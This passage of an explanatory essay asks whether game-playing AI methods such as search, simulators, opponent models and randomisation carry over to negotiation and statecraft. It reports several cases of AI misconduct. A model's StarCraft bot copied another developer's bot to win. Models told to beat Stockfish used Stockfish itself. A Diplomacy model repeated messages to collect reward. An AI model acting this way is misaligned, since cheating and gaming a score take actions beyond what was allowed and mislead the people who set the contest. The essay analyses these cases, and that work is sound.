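| Gin rummy | 75–79% | 52–54% | 10% |

Bargaining is the game closest to a real negotiation, though it still limits players to a fixed list of 121 actions. The program played it much worse when the hidden facts were not revealed, but matched or beat Gemini even then, so imperfect guesses can be good enough against a weak opponent.

The bigger obstacle outside games is the lack of written rules to translate into code. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, left one rule out of the description of a small board game and gave a language model examples of play instead. The model correctly coded the rules it had read but did not work out the missing one in any condition tested, even when the examples were chosen to show it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*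 (2026) notes that search can use such code immediately, but this assumes the code describes the game correctly.

### How search exploits a simulator's errors

Search looks for the option with the highest estimated value, and an option can come out on top because the simulator has overestimated it.

Suppose a company is choosing between two pricing plans, one worth $2 million and the other $1 million. Its simulator's estimate for each plan is equally likely to be $1 million too high or $1 million too low, and the two errors are independent. The company will choose the worse plan only if the simulator underrates the better plan and overrates the other, which happens a quarter of the time.

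Now suppose the company considers ten plans, and nine are worth $1 million each. If the simulator underrates the best plan, at least one of the others will almost certainly look better, so the company chooses wrongly about half the time. Considering more plans has made a mistake more likely. The chosen plan is also almost certain to earn $1 million less than the simulator predicted.

Errors in a simulator are often less random than this. The rule that Aguilar Martín left out decided the winner by counting pieces when the game reached its move limit. It settled only 2.5 per cent of games between random players, but about half of those between competent ones. Code without the rule could therefore get a perfect score when checked against random games, and it was at least 98 per cent accurate on the positions the search visited. Yet a program that searched with the faulty rules scored 40.4 per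 cent over 4,800 games against one with the correct rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both used the correct rules.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a rule that a check of this kind might miss:

$$\text{danger}=c\,(1-r)^{N}$$

Here $c$ is the loss in score if the rule is missing, $r$ is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and $N$ is the number of games in the check. In this case $c$ is 9.1 percentage points and $r$ is 0.025. A check of five games would miss the rule 88 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 8 points. A check of 100 games would miss it 8 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.7 points.

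The choice of test games can matter more than their number. Aguilar Martín deliberately gave a program for another game, Beacon, a faulty way of guessing the hidden facts. The program made no errors in 8,156 tests drawn from random games, but then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player revealed the fault.

A simulator of a rival state has the same weakness if its developers check it mainly against ordinary years. It could predict routine statements and troop movements almost perfectly and still be wrong during an ultimatum, when a government would most want to use it. Exercises against skilled people playing the rival would be a better check, but those people would also be guessing at the rival's behaviour.

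Planners can also limit how far the search moves from familiar behavior. Ataraxos lost 485 rating points when its developers removed the term that kept its search close to a tested policy. A company could prefer plans similar to ones that firms have tried, because it can check the simulator's predictions for those plans against actual results. It would then miss some unusual plans that would have worked.

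### Simulating the people involved

A language model can also play the rival, so nobody has to write down how the rival decides. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* describes a method from Gemp and colleagues (2024) that combines this idea with a solver. The language model acts as the simulator, and each move is an instruction about how to talk.

A union, for example, might choose between the instructions "open firmly" and "offer a compromise early", and an employer between similar ones. The model would write out many simulated negotiations for each pair of instructions. A solver could then use a small table of the average results to find an equilibrium between the instructions.

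The calculation is easy once the table exists, but the accuracy of its numbers depends on how closely the simulated employer resembles the real one. The available evidence is discouraging. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models often misjudged what other models would do. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated officials behaved much the same whatever characters the researchers gave them, so a union that rehearsed with such a model might meet the same average employer every time.

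Simulated people can also have weaknesses that real people lack. For example, the agents that imitated Diplomacy players responded mainly to how many messages Cicero sent. A search for the best negotiating strategy based on these agents would have favored sending as many messages as possible.

### Replacing the score

A search also needs a measure of success. This can be a proxy, a number that usually rises when things go well, such as market share or the number of deals closed. A proxy can fail as a training signal when a program finds a way to raise it without doing better. The model that Good Start Labs trained on Diplomacy began repeating its messages when each one earned a small reward. Profit is a better proxy for a company's success than any a government has for its national interest, but a company can raise this year's profit by neglecting next year's products.

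Another option is to have a language model judge each plan. Random mistakes by the judge slow training but don't ruin it. If a judge picks the better of two plans 70 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent, good plans have 40 per cent of the advantage they would have with a perfect judge. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so training needs about six times as many ($1/0.4^2$). Systematic mistakes don't average out. If a judge mistakes aggression for resolve, more comparisons will only teach the program to be more aggressive. A judge may also mark down a plan that is better than any it can understand.

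Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from what happens in the world. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists their examples of measurable signals, including resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results. People's opinions can also count if they reflect consequences, such as how a cake tastes.

Their best argument is that a program can generate new experience as it improves, while human examples are limited. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics program that learned briefly from human proofs and then produced more than 100 million proof steps by exploring on its own. It outperformed systems trained only on selected human data. However, AlphaProof could retry any problem and had a program to check each step, so its results show how well learning from experience works when feedback is exact and very easy to get.

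Real outcomes arrive more slowly than game scores. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the signal for reinforcement learning may weaken exponentially as the number of steps before the reward grows. If each step of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds 35 per cent of the time and a 50-step plan only about 0.5 per cent. A program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in an election campaign.

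This problem is more serious for contests that recur less often. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new negotiating policy raises its share of the gain from trade by two percentage points, and shares vary between deals with a standard deviation of 30 points. It would need about 3,500 negotiations under each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A retailer with 10,000 supplier contracts to renegotiate could run this test in a year, but a government that signs a major trade pact every few years could never complete enough negotiations.

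Developers can avoid the wait by rewarding each step that looks sensible to a reviewer. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Barak and Edelman's essay warns that such feedback may handicap a program. Reviewers will not reward a step if they cannot see why it is good, so a program trained this way has little chance to use insights they lack.

### Rivals who leave the list of moves

In October 2026, a tournament for the video game StarCraft showed that a contest can have strict rules that still don't cover every action. In StarSkirmish, each language model has an hour to write a bot, a program that then plays StarCraft against other bots. All the models' bots play as the Protoss faction on one of three maps.

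OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling to keep up, according to a Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). Its bot then downloaded and used Stardust, a leading Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen developed in 2020. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, removed the copied code and let Astra continue.

Reports differ on how well Astra did afterwards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) that McPheeters said within hours that the repaired version could beat top entrants. Slashdot reports that by Sunday he was asking whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and that two hours later he answered that it could not. These statements may refer to different opponents or versions of the bot.

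The rules of StarCraft limited what the bots could do on the map, but they did not stop a model from copying someone else's bot when it wrote its own. Even an accurate simulator of StarCraft would not have included that action. McPheeters also had to decide what penalty, if any, Astra should receive for the copying, and he could have disqualified it.

Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, considers the copying harmless in itself but not the first case of its kind. Fortune (2025) reported similar behaviour in chess, where Palisade Research told several models to beat the program Stockfish and some of them used Stockfish itself for help.

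Pluribus could not have done anything like this, because its program listed every action it could take. A general language model can propose actions that nobody listed, which is an advantage in an open-world contest. Copying Stardust took little strategic insight, though, and predicting how others will respond to an unlisted action is much harder than proposing one.

An open-ended list of actions also makes it more dangerous to train on an outcome score. If the score counts only wins, a bot that wins with stolen code scores as high as one that wins with its own. The developers would have to detect and penalise each new way of cheating, whereas a poker simulator does not let a player look at an opponent's cards.

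### Predicting opponents

Models of opponents depend less on a game's rules than search does. Developers can train one from records of what people saw and what they did next, without a score or a simulator. Lenders, shops and governments all have such records. Simulated cars learned from 30 minutes of human driving, which suggests that a small amount of data can be enough to learn common conventions.

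A model trained this way predicts what people do in familiar situations, and developers can transfer this ability outside games fairly easily. It is harder to predict how people would respond to an unusual plan, which still requires experiments or a good simulator. The result for the bargaining game suggests that the model also can't learn aims that people never reveal.

### Letting a plan steer the talk

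Cicero's method of writing messages to fit a plan does not itself need a score. A negotiator could decide to give way on delivery dates in return for a higher price, and a language model could write every message to fit that plan. Another program could check that the messages did not contradict the plan.

Cicero, however, relied on Diplomacy's rules both to choose its plans and to label its training messages. General language models mostly don't need such labels, because they can read and write plans in ordinary words. GPT-6 Astra's evil team carried out a scheme with several coordinated steps in Blood on the Clocktower. Choosing between two plans still requires some estimate of where each would lead.

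Researchers have also tried to build a list of moves out of free conversation. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* describes how Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for Werewolf by grouping similar messages from recorded games into a limited number of types and treating each type as a move. They could then apply counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind Pluribus. The method suits Werewolf because an accusation and a denial are easy to tell apart. It may suit trade negotiation less well, because two offers may differ only in one clause, and that clause may be the most important part.

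### Staying unpredictable

Randomising is the easiest ingredient to use without exact rules. The navy in the earlier example thought that a raid on harbour B would do damage of 1, when the true figure was 2. Its choices would have turned out as follows against an enemy who knew the true figures:

| Navy's policy | Average damage |
|---|---|
| Always guard A | 2.0 |
| Guard A three quarters of the time (the solver's answer with the wrong figure) | 1.5 |
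| Guard A 60 per cent of the time (the best answer with the right figure) | 1.2 |

Randomising gave the navy five eighths of the reduction in damage that a perfect calculation would have achieved, even with a figure that was wrong by half. Randomising would not have helped if a harbour had been missing from the list.

Language models tend to choose the action that looks best in the case before them, which makes them predictable. An ordinary program can fix this by getting a probability for each action from the model and picking an action at random according to those probabilities. Tax inspectors and security guards already benefit from random checks without having solved any game. But predictability is valuable in some contests. Allies want to know that a promise of help will hold, and a government that answered threats at random would frighten them as well as its enemies.

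### Whether long-range strategy pays

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but doubt this would make it much better at long-range strategy. They call a goal short-term if other people can judge the finished product on its own merits, as with a bridge design. Leaders of companies and countries have long-term goals, whose success is uncertain until years after the decision.

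Their main argument is that the real world is chaotic. Advanced weather models clearly beat simple ones over a few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the seasonal average. If politics and business work the same way, an elaborate plan that depends on dozens of moves and countermoves will fail however clever the planner is.

Barak and Edelman also argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average. Among Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above it, though the executives earned three times as much.

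Even an AI that was good at long-range planning would have to compete with people who also had AI. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser can explain how its proposal would raise revenue or market share. An AI chief executive might follow a plan with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only makes sense 20 moves later. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would trust it blindly.

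The argument from chaos is convincing when applied to detailed long-range plans, but a strategist can do well without them. Money, allies and technology are useful in almost any future, so a player can build them up without predicting which one will come. Success in a contest also depends on relative skill. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy has an advantage, even though neither can forecast next month's weather.

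Small advantages add up when contests are frequent. A player with a 52 per cent chance of winning each of 101 separate, equally important contests has about a 66 per cent chance of winning most of them. With 1,001 contests, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. This favours AI in trading, advertising and routine contracts, but helps it little in a one-off crisis.

The evidence from the Swedish tests is weaker. The tests measure only some of the abilities that help a leader, and companies may be poor at choosing the best candidates. The differences among people are also small compared with the hypothesized difference between people and AI, so we can infer little about the effect of the larger difference from a modest benefit of the smaller ones.

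In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That has changed, but the clearest gains beyond the human level have come where a program can check the result, as with mathematical proofs. A proof is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, because others can judge it as soon as it is finished. A reader of their essay disputed that definition, pointing out that Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

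### Whether most tasks are like chess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think that games give a misleading picture of what AI can do elsewhere. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human ability:

- **Computation.** People play chess worse than computers because they can't examine enough positions.
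- **The task itself.** In writing, there may be little room to do much better than a good human author.
- **Knowledge.** Medical researchers lack facts that nobody can get without running trials.

He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". If he is right, faster calculation would bring large gains in games but much smaller ones in most work.

Pluribus could pull far ahead of people at poker because good play requires calculating and mixing actions in exact proportions, and people are limited by computation. In trade talks, a negotiator who knew the other side's lowest acceptable terms would need very little calculation. The task can also limit how much greater skill improves the result. In one job negotiation exercise, pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, so no partner could have improved on that by more than 13 percentage points.

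In many real contests, competitors are limited by both computation and knowledge. A company pricing 50,000 products faces a computational problem, even if it also doesn't know its rivals' plans. There is also more room for one side to take a larger share of a deal than for both sides to create a larger total.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and professional canvassers, which supports the reply on persuasion in general. The finding is weaker evidence about persuading people to act against their own interests, since many people are glad to have given to charity.

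The reply also uses the history of chess to suggest how well the argument may hold up over time. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program could consistently beat a program alone. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since the release of AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Similarly, a manager with AI advisers might have an advantage over an AI manager for some years and then lose it. The loss would take much longer to notice in a boardroom than in chess, where everyone could see from the results when the human partner had become unnecessary.

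### The case for general strategic ability

Writers on AI risk such as Carlsmith and Amodei are concerned with general systems that might come to plan, persuade and invent better than people do, not with a poker program learning statecraft. The lack of an exact simulator is a weaker objection for these systems than for Pluribus.

Human strategists are the best evidence that human-level strategic skill does not require an exact simulator or a final score. Generals and negotiators became skilled without replaying the same war a million times. They learned from history, smaller contests and general knowledge of how people behave. We also have no particular reason to think that evolution brought human brains close to the limit of what is possible.

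Copies of one AI model could take part in thousands of important negotiations in a week, while a diplomat may take part in a few dozen in a career. The model's developers could then train the next version on all of that experience. This would apply Silver and Sutton's proposal to strategy and avoid much of the delay that makes learning from a single contest impractical.

Contests frequent enough to provide so much experience are mostly small and similar, such as sales, customer complaints and supplier contracts. To become better than people at managing a war or a trade dispute, the model would have to carry over what it learned from these small contests. In the negotiation experiments, skills carried over between tasks with a similar structure but not reliably to other tasks. The experiments used small models, so larger ones may do better, but nobody has shown that they do.

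The comparison with Go in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* works better for persuasion than for the other abilities that make up strategy. A developer can try thousands of messages on different people and find out within minutes who donated or changed their mind. Someone planning a coup or a war would get no such feedback before having to act.
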